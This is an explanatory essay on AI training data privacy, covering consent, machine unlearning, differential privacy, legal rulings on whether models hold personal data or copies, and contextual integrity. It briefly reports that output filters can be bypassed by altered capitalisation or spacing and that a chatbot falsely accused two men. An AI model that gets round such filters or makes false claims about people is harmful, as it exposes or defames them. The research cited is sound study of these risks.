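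Doctors accept patients' consent under this kind of uncertainty, but a surgeon can often say that about one patient in 200 will have a complication. A developer would struggle to give a comparable estimate, because the Pythia and multilingual-model estimates for email addresses differ by a factor of 18, and both come from old models and different collections of text. A single percentage would mislead people anyway, because it would overstate the risk for a post that nobody copied and understate it for one that was widely copied.

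The woman also controls only one of the copies. Suppose 16 people quote her post on other sites. If she refuses consent and the developer honours her refusal, the number of copies in the training data falls from 17 to 16. The developer could search for the other 16 by matching the text, but the search would miss her sister's differently worded account of the same events. The biographies suggest that a model could learn from that account too. Refusing protects her well only if nobody else has repeated what she wrote, and in that case the model probably wouldn't have memorized it.

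She can't easily check afterwards either. She would need the model's probabilities and several hundred comparable posts that weren't in its training data, and she can't get either from an ordinary chatbot window.

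## Can consent be withdrawn once a model has been trained?

Suppose the woman on the epilepsy forum agreed to AI training and changes her mind a year later. The GDPR lets her withdraw her consent at any time, though the training already done stays lawful. (If the developer had relied on legitimate interest rather than consent, she would have to object to the processing instead.) Article 17 also lets her demand that the developer erase her data, and it must then delete its copy of her post unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. It is less clear whether the developer has to do anything about the model, because lawyers disagree about whether the model contains her data and engineers have no easy way to remove it.

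### Deleting the post and training again

Deleting the stored post takes little effort and keeps it out of the developer's next model, but it does not change the current model's parameters. Article 19 of the GDPR requires the developer to report the deletion to anyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Companies that scraped the forum themselves did not get the data from the developer, so it will not notify them.

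The surest remedy is to delete the post and train a new model from scratch. Pistilli and Trevelin warn that some effects may survive even this, but that could happen only if the new training data contained her words from another source, such as a quotation on another site or text generated by an older model.

Retraining is very expensive, though. Meta reported that the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 30.8 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) to train. At $2 an hour, that is about $62 million, which nobody will spend to remove one forum post. But developers regularly train new models, and leaving her post out of the next one adds almost nothing to the cost. A developer could therefore promise that a withdrawal will take effect when it retires the current model. It can't make that promise for an open-weight model, because other people keep their own copies.

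### Retraining one part of a model

In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed a form of exact removal that requires less computation than full retraining. It is called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated" training. The developer divides the training data into shards, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice. When the woman withdraws, the developer goes back to the last copy saved before her post was added and retrains that one model from there without it. The guarantee is as strong as for full retraining, because none of the other models was trained on her post.

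With 20 equal shards, one withdrawal costs at most a twentieth of a full training run. But if K people withdraw at once and their data is scattered at random over S shards, the expected share of shards to retrain is

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ.

With 20 shards, this is 40% for 10 withdrawals and over 99% for 100. In the researchers' own tests, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records, but only 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

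SISA also reduces accuracy, since each small model learns from only a fraction of the data. That makes it a poor fit for large language models, whose ability depends largely on training on all the data together. And if the woman wrote ten posts, they may be in ten different shards. The developer could put all of one person's posts in the same shard, but would then have to keep a record of who wrote what, which is itself a privacy concern.

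### Approximate unlearning

Most research on machine unlearning (removing the influence of chosen data without retraining the whole model) now looks for something faster and less exact. A common method runs training partly in reverse. If L is the usual penalty for predicting text badly, the software adjusts the finished model to reduce

−L(text to forget) + λ · L(text to keep),

where λ sets how much weight to give to preserving the model's other abilities. The model gets worse at predicting the woman's post and, with luck, stays about as good at everything else. This might take hours instead of months, but it comes with no proof that her post's influence is gone. The developer has to test for it, and the tests have been discouraging.

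In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested models after applying unlearning methods meant to remove knowledge of certain news articles and books. With methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models still retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. When the researchers stored the parameters at four-bit precision, a routine way to make a model run on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83%. The likely reason is that these methods change each parameter only slightly, so rounding often produces the same value as it would have without unlearning.

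In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the models on some of them, and asked about the others. They chose the facts so that learning some would not help a model guess the rest. The models still recovered 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the parameters.

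Tests of unlearning can also miss leaks if they check only a model's most likely answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, sampled many answers to each question and found that supposedly forgotten information kept reappearing. As with extraction, the risk grows with repeated queries. If unlearning cuts the chance of a leak to 1% per query, someone who asks 100 times still has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

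*MUSE* (2024), by Shi, Lee and colleagues, compared eight unlearning methods and found that most could at least partly stop a model from reproducing a text. But only one avoided serious leaks about which texts had been in the training data. The methods also worked poorly when requests came one after another, as they constantly would at a company with millions of users.

These experiments show that if a model outputs nothing about the woman's post, that is only weak evidence that the post is gone, though they don't show that good approximate unlearning is impossible. She would also have trouble checking for herself. Tests for whether a text was in the training data can provide evidence but not definitive proof, as the researcher Ivan Habernal noted in a 2026 talk summarised in RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*.

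### Removing data and stopping output

Even perfect unlearning might not give someone who withdraws consent what she wants. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), by Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, distinguishes two aims that lawmakers tend to conflate, neither of which achieves the other: removing the influence of particular training data, and stopping the model from producing certain output.

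If the developer removes the woman's post, the model may still connect her town, her job and her epilepsy, because it learned about them from her sister's account. It can also infer things that no training text stated. Conversely, the developer can stop the model from mentioning her without removing her post from the parameters. Whether she needs the post removed or the output stopped depends on why she withdrew consent. If she fears that her employer will find out, she needs the output to stop. If she objects to a company profiting from what she wrote for other patients, stopping the output doesn't address her objection, because the company still benefits from her post.

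The usual way to stop a model from outputting certain text is a filter that checks each answer and blocks the forbidden text before the user sees it. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2023), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact copy of a model's training text. Users could get round it by asking for the same passage in capital letters or with altered spacing.

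Filters on names block too much. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to print certain names, including those of two men it had earlier falsely accused. It also could not name anyone else who shared those names. To run a name filter, the company must also keep a list of the people who asked it to forget them. Filters work only while the company controls the software, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without one.

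The EDPB has more or less accepted these limits. According to the law-firm blog Privacy World, the EDPB concedes in its July 2026 draft guidelines on scraping that nobody can currently delete personal data from a trained model in any real sense, yet it still counts filters in a developer's favour. Privacy World objects that a filter only hides the data. It also questions the EDPB's comparison with search engines, which can remove a result about one person on request, in a way that the person can check.

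A filter that stops anyone from getting a person's post out of a chatbot makes her safer, whatever the model's parameters contain. The objection that filters don't remove the post from the model seems right, but it goes too far in treating them as no help to her.

### Removing duplicates before training

Models memorize repeated text most readily, so developers can reduce the need for unlearning by removing duplicates before training. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in the C4 dataset. Models trained on deduplicated text produced memorized passages about a tenth as often and, unusually for a privacy measure, were no worse at predicting new text.

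Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that a sequence appearing ten times in the training data came up roughly 1,000 times as often in a model's output as one appearing once. Reducing ten copies to one therefore cuts the risk by far more than a factor of ten. But deduplication can't undo anything in a finished model, and it misses people whose details appear in many different wordings.

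### When one person's withdrawal exposes another

A developer short of time might remove only the records that are easiest to attack. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) tried this on image classifiers in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They ranked the training pictures by how easily an attacker could tell that each was in the training data, removed the most exposed ones and trained again. Some of the remaining pictures, which had been safe in the first model, became exposed in the new one.

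The effect suggests that how much a model memorizes a record depends partly on what else is in the data. On the epilepsy forum, a post about an uncommon kind of seizure may not stand out much among a few similar posts. If the people who wrote the others withdraw, it will stand out more. This example extrapolates from pictures to posts, and nobody has shown how large the effect would be in a leading language model.

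It would be strange to refuse the woman's withdrawal for this reason, since she has no duty to leave her medical history in the training data to protect strangers. But a developer can't assume that honouring a request always improves privacy. Even the person who withdraws may lose some. Chen, Zhang and colleagues showed in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2021) that an attacker who can compare a model before and after a deletion can sometimes tell whose record was removed more easily than they could have detected that record from the original model alone.

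### Limiting every record's influence from the start

Differential privacy avoids the problem of removal by making sure that no single record matters much in the first place. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ by one record, let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let S be any set of models it might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

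Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε and δ are both zero, the record makes no difference. As ε grows, the record can have more influence. The number δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails.

To train a language model this way, the software calculates how each sequence would change the parameters, shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The noise hides any one sequence's contribution, but the model still learns patterns that thousands of sequences share.

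Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular sequence was in the training data. Leaving aside δ, nothing the observer learns from the model can justify raising that estimate above e²/(1 + e²), or about 88%. If the initial estimate is 0.1%, the limit is about 0.7%. These limits are worst cases, and real attacks usually do much less well. When Google prompted VaultGemma with 50-token passages from training documents, it found no sign that the model had memorized the next 50 tokens.

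This method produces a much weaker model. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. On hard science questions, mostly with four options each, it scored 26.5%, barely better than guessing, compared with 38.4% for Gemma 3. Google judged VaultGemma to be about as capable overall as ordinary models from five years earlier. Trivia is probably an especially harsh test, because a model often has to learn an obscure fact from very few sequences, which the method is designed to prevent.

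### A sequence is not a person

The guarantee covers one sequence, but a person may appear in many. If k sequences concern the same person, the limit for all of them together is k times ε.

| Sequences about her | Guaranteed ε | Highest belief from a 50% start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10 | 20 | almost 100% |

With ten sequences, the guarantee is practically worthless. (The table leaves out δ, which also grows.) The model may not have memorized her details, but the mathematics no longer rules it out. Google accepts that VaultGemma can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain. The guarantee would therefore give little protection to the crime victim whose address hundreds of news sites repeated.

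A developer could instead limit the influence of each person's data as a whole. A company training on its own users' chats can feasibly do this, since it knows which account each chat came from. A developer training on scraped text would first have to work out which pages concern the same person, including pages by other people that don't name her.

This protection covers the woman whether she agreed, refused or was never asked, and it still holds if she forgets to withdraw. It even makes withdrawal less important, because a model trained with her one post is guaranteed to be much like a model trained without it. But it doesn't give anyone permission to use the post. If she has a claim against a company for copying what she wrote for other patients, she still has that claim even if the model learns very little from her in particular. The method also doesn't stop the model from learning what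 patients like her have in common, as Bun and colleagues pointed out in the dispute over the census.

### Does a model contain personal data?

The woman's rights over the finished model depend on whether it contains her personal data. If it does, storing and running the model is continued processing of that data, and her right to erasure covers the model's parameters. If it doesn't, she can make requests only about training files, prompts and answers.

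Hamburg's data protection authority took the second view in a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. It argued that a model holds fragments of words and the mathematical relationships between them, none of which refers to an individual the way an account number does. It therefore concluded that merely storing a model is not processing personal data. People could still use their rights over a chatbot's prompts and answers. Unlawful training would not make it unlawful for someone else to use the model afterwards.

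The argument about fragments is not very convincing. A sentence in an ordinary text file also consists of pieces that mean little by themselves, and what matters is whether someone can extract information about a person. The authority's better argument was that extraction may take disproportionate effort. That is true of many models and many people, but it can't be true of all of them, because models have reproduced real email addresses when prompted with the text that came before them.

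The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, requires regulators to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if extracting personal data about people in the training set and obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both very unlikely, taking into account all the means that someone might reasonably use. The developer has to document why it thinks the model meets this standard.

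This fits the evidence on memorization better than a general rule in either direction. A post that would take 3 × 10²¹ queries to extract poses no realistic risk, while an email address that appears within a few hundred queries clearly does. But the woman can't know in advance whether her right applies to the model, and the developer has the evidence that would settle it. There would be a good case for treating a differentially private model as anonymous with respect to single sequences.

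### Does a model contain copies?

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law, which protects an author's expression, not the people a text describes. If a model outputs in new words that the woman has epilepsy, it copies nobody's expression but may well reveal personal data. A model that reproduces a pop song's lyrics may copy expression without revealing personal data. So a ruling about song lyrics doesn't decide whether she can have her post erased.

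In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case over song lyrics brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* reports that the court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained reproductions of the lyrics, and that it was irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values. An exception in EU law permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the court accepted that this exception covers training, provided the model doesn't memorize the works.

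The same court went further in July 2026, in a case that GEMA brought against the music generator Suno. According to Conventus Law, GEMA entered only the lyrics, a style and a title, repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times, and got back the melodies of six well-known songs. Suno argued that its parameters could not hold even 1% of its training data. The court rejected this argument, in effect because the parameters only had to hold those six songs. It also held that if developers can't prevent memorization with current technology, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. Suno can still appeal, but if the injunction stands, it bars Suno from keeping the memorized songs in a model in Germany. Without reliable unlearning, Suno might have to retrain the model or take it off German servers.

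In 2025, an English court ruled the opposite way, finding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of photographs from the agency Getty Images. A guest post on a copyright blog, *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, similarly criticizes the Munich court for treating statistical patterns that might produce a text as a fixed copy of it. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that such patterns can be a copy. They say that if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of a work from a model, the model is a copy of that work, even if no one ever reconstructs it.

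In *Probabilistic "Copies"*, Lemley and Cooper expect American courts, which have not yet decided the point, to settle somewhere in between. They predict that a model will count as a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to get the work out. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* would probably qualify, since Llama 3.1 70B produces practically the whole book from the same prompt every time. A passage that would take longer than the age of the universe to appear would not. Lemley and Cooper find this unsatisfying as policy but think it the likeliest reading of current law. Much depends on it, because if a model is a copy, then everyone who downloads it makes another one. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits they discuss.)

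This predicted test looks a lot like the EDPB's, since both depend on how easily someone can extract the material. The same experiment could therefore be evidence in both kinds of case, though the judge and the regulator would ask different questions about it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union may soon give some guidance on copyright. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), published in November, Maciej Szpunar gave its judges non-binding advice on *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's chatbot reused its articles. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on those articles. He added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected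 works, but warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional.

Google had also argued that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly license chatbots to reuse them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Szpunar rejected this argument. The case concerns a special right of press publishers, so his answer does not directly apply to forum posts. But someone who thinks the woman consented to training by posting in public makes much the same argument as Google.

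### Orders to delete whole models

Regulators have sometimes avoided the difficulty of removing one person's data by ordering a company to delete the entire model. The FTC did this in 2021 to Everalbum, whose app stored people's photographs. The agency alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photographs and the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. The FTC made similar demands of WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 over an app that collected children's data without their parents' permission. It did the same in 2023 with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over face recognition in its shops.

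These orders took away what the companies had gained from the data, which a fine may not do. But none of them concerned a general-purpose language model. Everalbum trained its models on a known collection of its own users' data, and few outsiders relied on the models. Deleting the model behind a leading chatbot would affect hundreds of millions of users, most of whom have no connection with the complaint.

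European regulators can also order deletion. In 2022, Italy's authority fined Clearview AI €20 million for scraping billions of photographs of faces and ordered it to delete the data of people in Italy. This was possible because Clearview kept a searchable database. Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, authorities may order a developer to erase the unlawfully used part of a dataset or, where that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. The order must be proportionate. A regulator could probably justify one against a developer that had ignored thousands of refusals, but could hardly do so on behalf of one woman who had agreed to the training and then changed her mind.

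## Does contextual integrity give a better standard than consent?

Suppose a school turns down the woman from the epilepsy forum because a chatbot has revealed her seizures. Most people would think something had gone wrong, even if she had agreed to AI training. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains this reaction without relying on consent. She argues that a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the context it comes from.

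### The five parts of a flow

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, wanted to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, where the watchers often see only what any passer-by could. She borrowed the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life divides into spheres, such as medicine and politics, each with its own standard of justice, and argued that each sphere also has its own norms about information. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, summarises the two kinds she described: norms of appropriateness, which concern what it is fitting to reveal in a context, and norms of distribution, which concern who may pass it on. For example, a patient tells her doctor about her seizures, but the doctor may not tell the patient's neighbours.

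Nissenbaum (2010) argues in *Privacy in Context* that privacy is a right to the appropriate flow of personal information, not a right to control it or restrict access to it. *Privacy*, a chapter of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, gives an example. Many people would not mind their doctor sharing their medical records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company.

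A full description of an information flow has five parts: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition on which the information passes). Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, says that leaving out any of these makes the description ambiguous. She identifies people by their roles, so it matters that the recipient is a doctor and not just "person A".

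Consent is only one transmission principle. Information can also pass in confidence, in exchange for similar information, for money, or because the law requires it. Taxpayers must report their earnings whether or not they consent, and a judge can authorize a search without the suspect's permission. In a 2025 lecture, also called *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum complained that "notice and choice" reduces privacy to one of the five parts, the transmission principle, and accepts only consent as its value. She said that a person's consent may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

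To judge a new practice under contextual integrity, one first describes the flow of information and compares it with the entrenched norms of the context, meaning the ones people there already follow. If the flow departs from them, there is a presumption against it. But some new flows are improvements, so a second step compares the new practice with the old one, considering who gains and loses, general values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the context.

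The last of these is the most distinctive. Employers would like to know which applicants are healthy, and weighing their interests against the patients' may not give a clear answer. Nissenbaum points out that patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which endangers their own health and other people's. Confidentiality therefore serves the purpose of medicine as well as the patient's interests. The same reasoning may also justify reporting a patient's infectious disease to public health officials without her consent.

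### From a support group to an employer

Suppose a developer scrapes the woman's post about her seizures. A year later she applies for a job at another school, and someone there asks a chatbot about her by name. It answers that she has epilepsy and that her seizures recently came back. The model or its search tool would have to connect her pseudonym with her name, which is unlikely for any one post but clearly possible.

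| | Her post | Into training | Out to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Her, as a patient | Her, as one of millions of writers | Her, as a job applicant |
| Sender | Her | The forum's website | The chatbot, or the company running it |
| Recipient | Other patients | An AI developer | A possible employer |
| Information type | Symptoms, medication, daily life | The same text | A named person's diagnosis |
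| Transmission principle | Mutual help, under a pseudonym | Copying without notice | An answer on request, without her knowledge |

The original flow fits the norms of a support group, where patients describe their symptoms to people who will share theirs in return. Anyone could open the page, but that doesn't make everyone an appropriate recipient. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about shopping, where ten people who each glance into your trolley on a different day learn much less than one company that records its contents every time.

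When the developer copies the post, the words stay the same but the recipient and the transmission principle change, so there is a presumption against the flow. The second step is less clear. The developer and its users gain, while the woman gains little and takes on some risk. It also seems unfair for a company to profit from what patients gave each other for nothing. A support group depends on candour, and members who expect AI companies to read their posts may write less. On the other hand, a model that has learned from patients could serve the purpose of health care by helping many more people with epilepsy.

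The result probably depends on the model. Training a tool for neurologists would be easy to defend if the developer limited each post's influence and kept the model from reproducing the text. Training a general-purpose model would be much harder to defend if its developer could not say where the information would end up. The five parts don't capture this difference well, because the same developer might copy the same post for either purpose. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to add the use of the information as a sixth part, and by 2019 she was inclined to agree.

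The answer to the employer fails both steps. The recipient now has power over her income, and she doesn't know that the exchange took place. If forum posts regularly reached employers, patients would stop writing them. The sender is harder to identify. *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025) describes a Brussels symposium on contextual integrity where researchers debated how to treat a generative AI tool as a sender and did not settle the question. But the answer fails whether the sender is the chatbot or the company.

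A consent standard would give different results. If the woman had accepted terms that let the forum share posts with "partners", a company could argue that she had agreed to everything that followed, including the answer to the school. That answer is still wrong under contextual integrity. But if she had refused AI training, the theory might still allow the neurologists' tool. Someone who accepts Healey's account of consent will find this hard to accept, because only the woman can waive any claim she has against the developer. Nissenbaum could reply that people have only the claims over information that legitimate norms give them. That reply is convincing for tax returns, but less so for something a person wrote about her own illness. The theory seems better at explaining what is wrong with the answer to the employer than at showing that the woman should have no say over training.

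### Why text is hard to sort by context

A developer who wanted to respect context would have to work out where each text came from and what norms applied there. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) explain in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that this is difficult because the developer would need to know in which contexts a secret may be shared, which words reveal it, and who is entitled to know it.

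In their main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting a divorce. Bob asks who will get custody of the children, and later tells Charlie the news. Deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's question, which reveals the divorce to any reader who knows that custody disputes usually follow divorces. Deleting the whole conversation still leaves Bob's message to Charlie, in a conversation that Alice never joined.

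A developer also can't assume that information is no longer private because many people know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, for over a year before publishing anything. Their emails could have repeated the same names hundreds of times, and a model trained on them could have revealed a source. Norms also change over time. The findings became public, but the sources must stay secret more or less forever, and a model trained once on a fixed collection does not adjust to changes in what may be shared.

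People who text a crisis helpline expect it to share nothing with outsiders, except to prevent serious harm. Brown and colleagues report that the helpline Crisis Text Line admitted sharing data to help a company improve its customer service software. In their view, sharing anything from such conversations violates the texters' expectations.

They also stress that "publicly accessible does not mean public-intended". One programmer put his name, address and phone number on the code-sharing site GitHub so that people could contact him about his work. Researchers later extracted those details from a language model, in a context unrelated to his work.

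Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text explicitly intended for the public. A company could then adapt a model to a user's private messages, as long as nobody else used the result. This rule is much easier to apply than judging every sentence separately, since a developer could decide source by source, including encyclopaedias but leaving out support groups. It would probably keep out the woman's post. But the rule depends on whose intention counts. A reporter who names a crime victim intends the article for everyone, while the victim may have wanted no one to read it.

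### Training has no settled norms

People have had centuries to work out what doctors may repeat, but only a few years to think about AI training. At the Brussels symposium, Bilgesu Sumer asked whether generative AI needs additional parameters or just more limits on scraping. She observed that people who deliberately post in public may still not expect a company to train AI on their posts.

Nissenbaum accepts that many new practices have no obvious predecessor. In those cases, she says, one can describe the flow of information and go straight to its effects on interests, values and purposes. This keeps the theory usable, but it gives up an important presumption against the new practice, because there is no old norm to compare it with. The developer and its critics then have to argue about harms and benefits from scratch.

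For the epilepsy forum, this concession may be unnecessary. The group already has a norm about where members' stories should go, and one can apply it to AI developers even though nobody had them in mind. A restaurant reviewer, by contrast, wants strangers to read the review and isn't writing for a particular group, so it is hard to say which norm training would break. Contextual integrity should therefore give firmer answers for text from medicine, friendship or therapy than for the large amount of text that people publish without any clear context.

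### Unjust norms and slow changes

Existing norms may be bad. Nissenbaum initially favours them because they usually reflect a compromise between different interests. She expects critics to call this naive and say that practices survive because they suit the powerful. She hopes the second step will expose the bad ones.

Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) argue in *What's Privacy Good for?* that a theory based on norms cannot find fault with practices that have become normal. They say the theory cannot identify a violation if everyone posts photographs, even when new software can turn those photographs into fake pornography. The example seems wrong, because even if posting photographs is normal, the fake image is new information that goes to new recipients for a purpose nobody accepted.

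The objection works better against slow changes. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, argues that a company can move in small steps and wait for people to get used to each one. By the time it reaches a practice that would once have shocked them, nothing departs from the current norm. Scraping could go this way. If everyone eventually expects AI companies to copy support groups, that expectation will count in the companies' favour. (The "reasonable expectations" of EU law may be open to the same drift.)

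Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026), in *CA-CI*, try to prevent this by adding a minimum that norms cannot lower. They take it from the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which assesses people's lives by what they are actually able to do and be. Nussbaum's ten central capabilities include bodily health, practical reason (planning one's own life) and control over one's environment, which covers seeking work on an equal basis with others. Under the combined framework, an information flow is permissible only if it suits its context and leaves everyone's dignity secure. In an earlier version, from the Brussels symposium, a gain in one capability could not make up for pushing someone below the minimum in another.

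The 2026 version also makes purpose an explicit part of every flow. Roemmich and colleagues illustrate this with Foodinho, an Italian food delivery company. When a customer rates a delivery so that the company can assess its service, the flow fits the norms of a marketplace. If the company uses the same rating to decide which riders get work, it is unclear whether the flow is appropriate. Roemmich and colleagues therefore ask how this use affects riders' dignity, and conclude that secret profiling for automated job decisions undermines riders' practical reason and their control over their working lives. They recommend notice and consent, along with ways for riders to see and contest their ratings. A rider who needs the income can hardly refuse consent, so the chance to contest a rating probably protects riders more.

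On this version, the chatbot's answer to the school would still be impermissible even if every applicant came to expect such answers, because it damages the woman's chance of getting work on equal terms. This version is less helpful about training, which doesn't obviously push her below any minimum if the model never outputs anything about her. The minimums are also still vague, and Roemmich and colleagues list templates for assessing them as future work.

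### Facts, inferences and raw data

Nissenbaum's norms concern information that means something to people, such as a diagnosis or a salary. Companies often infer such information from other data. Nissenbaum compares this to a food chain, in which facts higher up are made from data lower down. Companies tend to assume that being allowed to hold the lower data also allows them to hold whatever they can infer from it. Under that assumption, Target was entitled to work out which customers were pregnant because it already had their purchase records.

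She rejects that assumption. A bomb made of fertiliser needs different rules from a bag of fertiliser, even though every ingredient is harmless on its own. Likewise, a new fact about a person needs its own assessment, with its own recipient and transmission principle. Sometimes the danger of what people can do with the ingredients also justifies restricting the ingredients themselves. The United States tightened its rules on Social Security numbers after people saw thieves using them to steal identities, and its government has proposed registering large purchases of ammonium nitrate.

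Contextual integrity can judge what happens to inferred information, since an inferred pregnancy is as meaningful as a disclosed one. Gajavalli and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that the theory leaves out such information altogether. The theory has a more serious gap with what Nissenbaum calls "data primitives", such as mouse clicks, satellite coordinates and readings from a phone's motion sensor. Nobody has norms about these because they mean nothing to anyone until someone interprets them. For example, a maker of sensors for large buildings told researchers that privacy was irrelevant to its products, which recorded only temperature, light and motion, even though the readings could show where people were in the building.

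She has no full solution, but she proposes that companies open such inferences to inspection and have to show that the inferences do no harm. She also points out that rival theories face the same difficulty, since people can't meaningfully consent to the collection of sensor readings if they don't know what the readings reveal.

The forum post is ordinary language, so people can still judge its flow into training despite this gap. The gap matters after that, because the tiny changes the post makes to a model's parameters are about as meaningless to a human reader as a motion sensor's output, and no community has a norm about them. The theory can assess a model's inputs and outputs, but it offers little help in assessing what the model contains.

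Because companies can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, Engelmann and Nissenbaum want privacy rules to depend on the data's recipient and use as well as its type. Even these rules may not cover the compositional harms that KC and colleagues describe.

### Who applies the theory

Under a consent rule, people decide whether their own data may be used. Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that this asks too much of them, however clear the privacy policy. But if the woman on the forum doesn't decide what is appropriate, a judge, a regulator or the developer has to.

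Diamantis imagines a neutral judge trying to apply the theory. The judge must first identify the context, which the parties will dispute. Supporters of the theory have compared Google's search engine to a public library, which keeps its readers' searches confidential. Google could reply that its users are customers. It could also accept the comparison and point out that libraries ask for identification before they lend books, which might let Google demand a driving licence before every search. In the forum case, the developer would presumably say the context is publishing on the open web, not health care.

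Under contextual integrity, a judge has to weigh freedom, efficiency, security and democracy with no ranking among them. Some practices plainly violate a consent rule, such as collecting data without telling anyone. Diamantis thinks contextual integrity may have no such clear violations, and that the uncertainty will favour companies, which can afford better lawyers and can try a slightly different practice whenever they lose.

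Diamantis grants that contextual integrity may still be the best theory available, and he does not claim that consent works better. He suggests looking at the context from one party's point of view, ranking the values, or banning a few practices outright, but he doubts that the result would still be contextual integrity. The first suggestion would help the woman a good deal, since from her point of view the context is a support group.

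His criticism is strongest against using the theory as a test in court. A legislature or regulator could instead apply it once and write the result into a rule, such as "no one may supply an employer with health information taken from a patient forum". A judge could apply that rule without deciding what democracy requires. In her 2025 lecture, Nissenbaum called for substantive limits of this kind, a fresh look at American sector-specific laws, and experts from each field to help write the rules. Companies would lobby over the wording, but they also influence consent, because they write the consent forms.

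### Asking people what they accept

Researchers can try to measure norms, usually with vignette surveys, in which people read a one- or two-sentence description of a flow and say how acceptable it is. The researchers vary one part of the flow at a time to see which changes affect the answers. For the forum, a question might be: "Is it acceptable for a patient forum to share a member's post about her seizures with an AI developer, if the developer removes her name?" Another version would replace the developer with a hospital, or require her permission instead of the removal of her name.

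In studies by Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum, people rated such flows on a scale from −100 to +100. Nissenbaum reports that respondents cared where a company got information even when it was available in public records. This is good evidence against the view that any use of information is acceptable once it is public.

Frederic Gerdon surveyed 1,682 people in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom about using data for public benefit, in one of the larger recent studies in Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider's report. The survey's vignettes covered four types of data (health, location, energy use and social media), three recipients (university researchers, researchers at an internet company and public agencies) and safeguards such as opt-in, opt-out and an ethics board. Germans were markedly reluctant to share data under some of these safeguards. British respondents were mostly negative because they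 wanted more control over their data. The sample came from a commercial online panel and may overrepresent people who are comfortable with technology.

The British answers complicate the case for replacing consent with norms. If people have a settled expectation that others will ask before using their data, contextual integrity leads back to consent, even where asking for it doesn't work.

There seems to be no comparable survey about training data. A study of chatbot users' privacy expectations, still at the design stage in 2025, was to cover what companies do with users' conversations. When someone at the symposium suggested including the sources of training data, the researchers agreed that these mattered but said they would be hard to cover fully. Each added factor multiplies the number of vignettes. Gerdon's four types of data, three recipients and three safeguards already make 36 combinations.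 Adding two possible purposes for a model, and whether it can reproduce its training text, would make 144.

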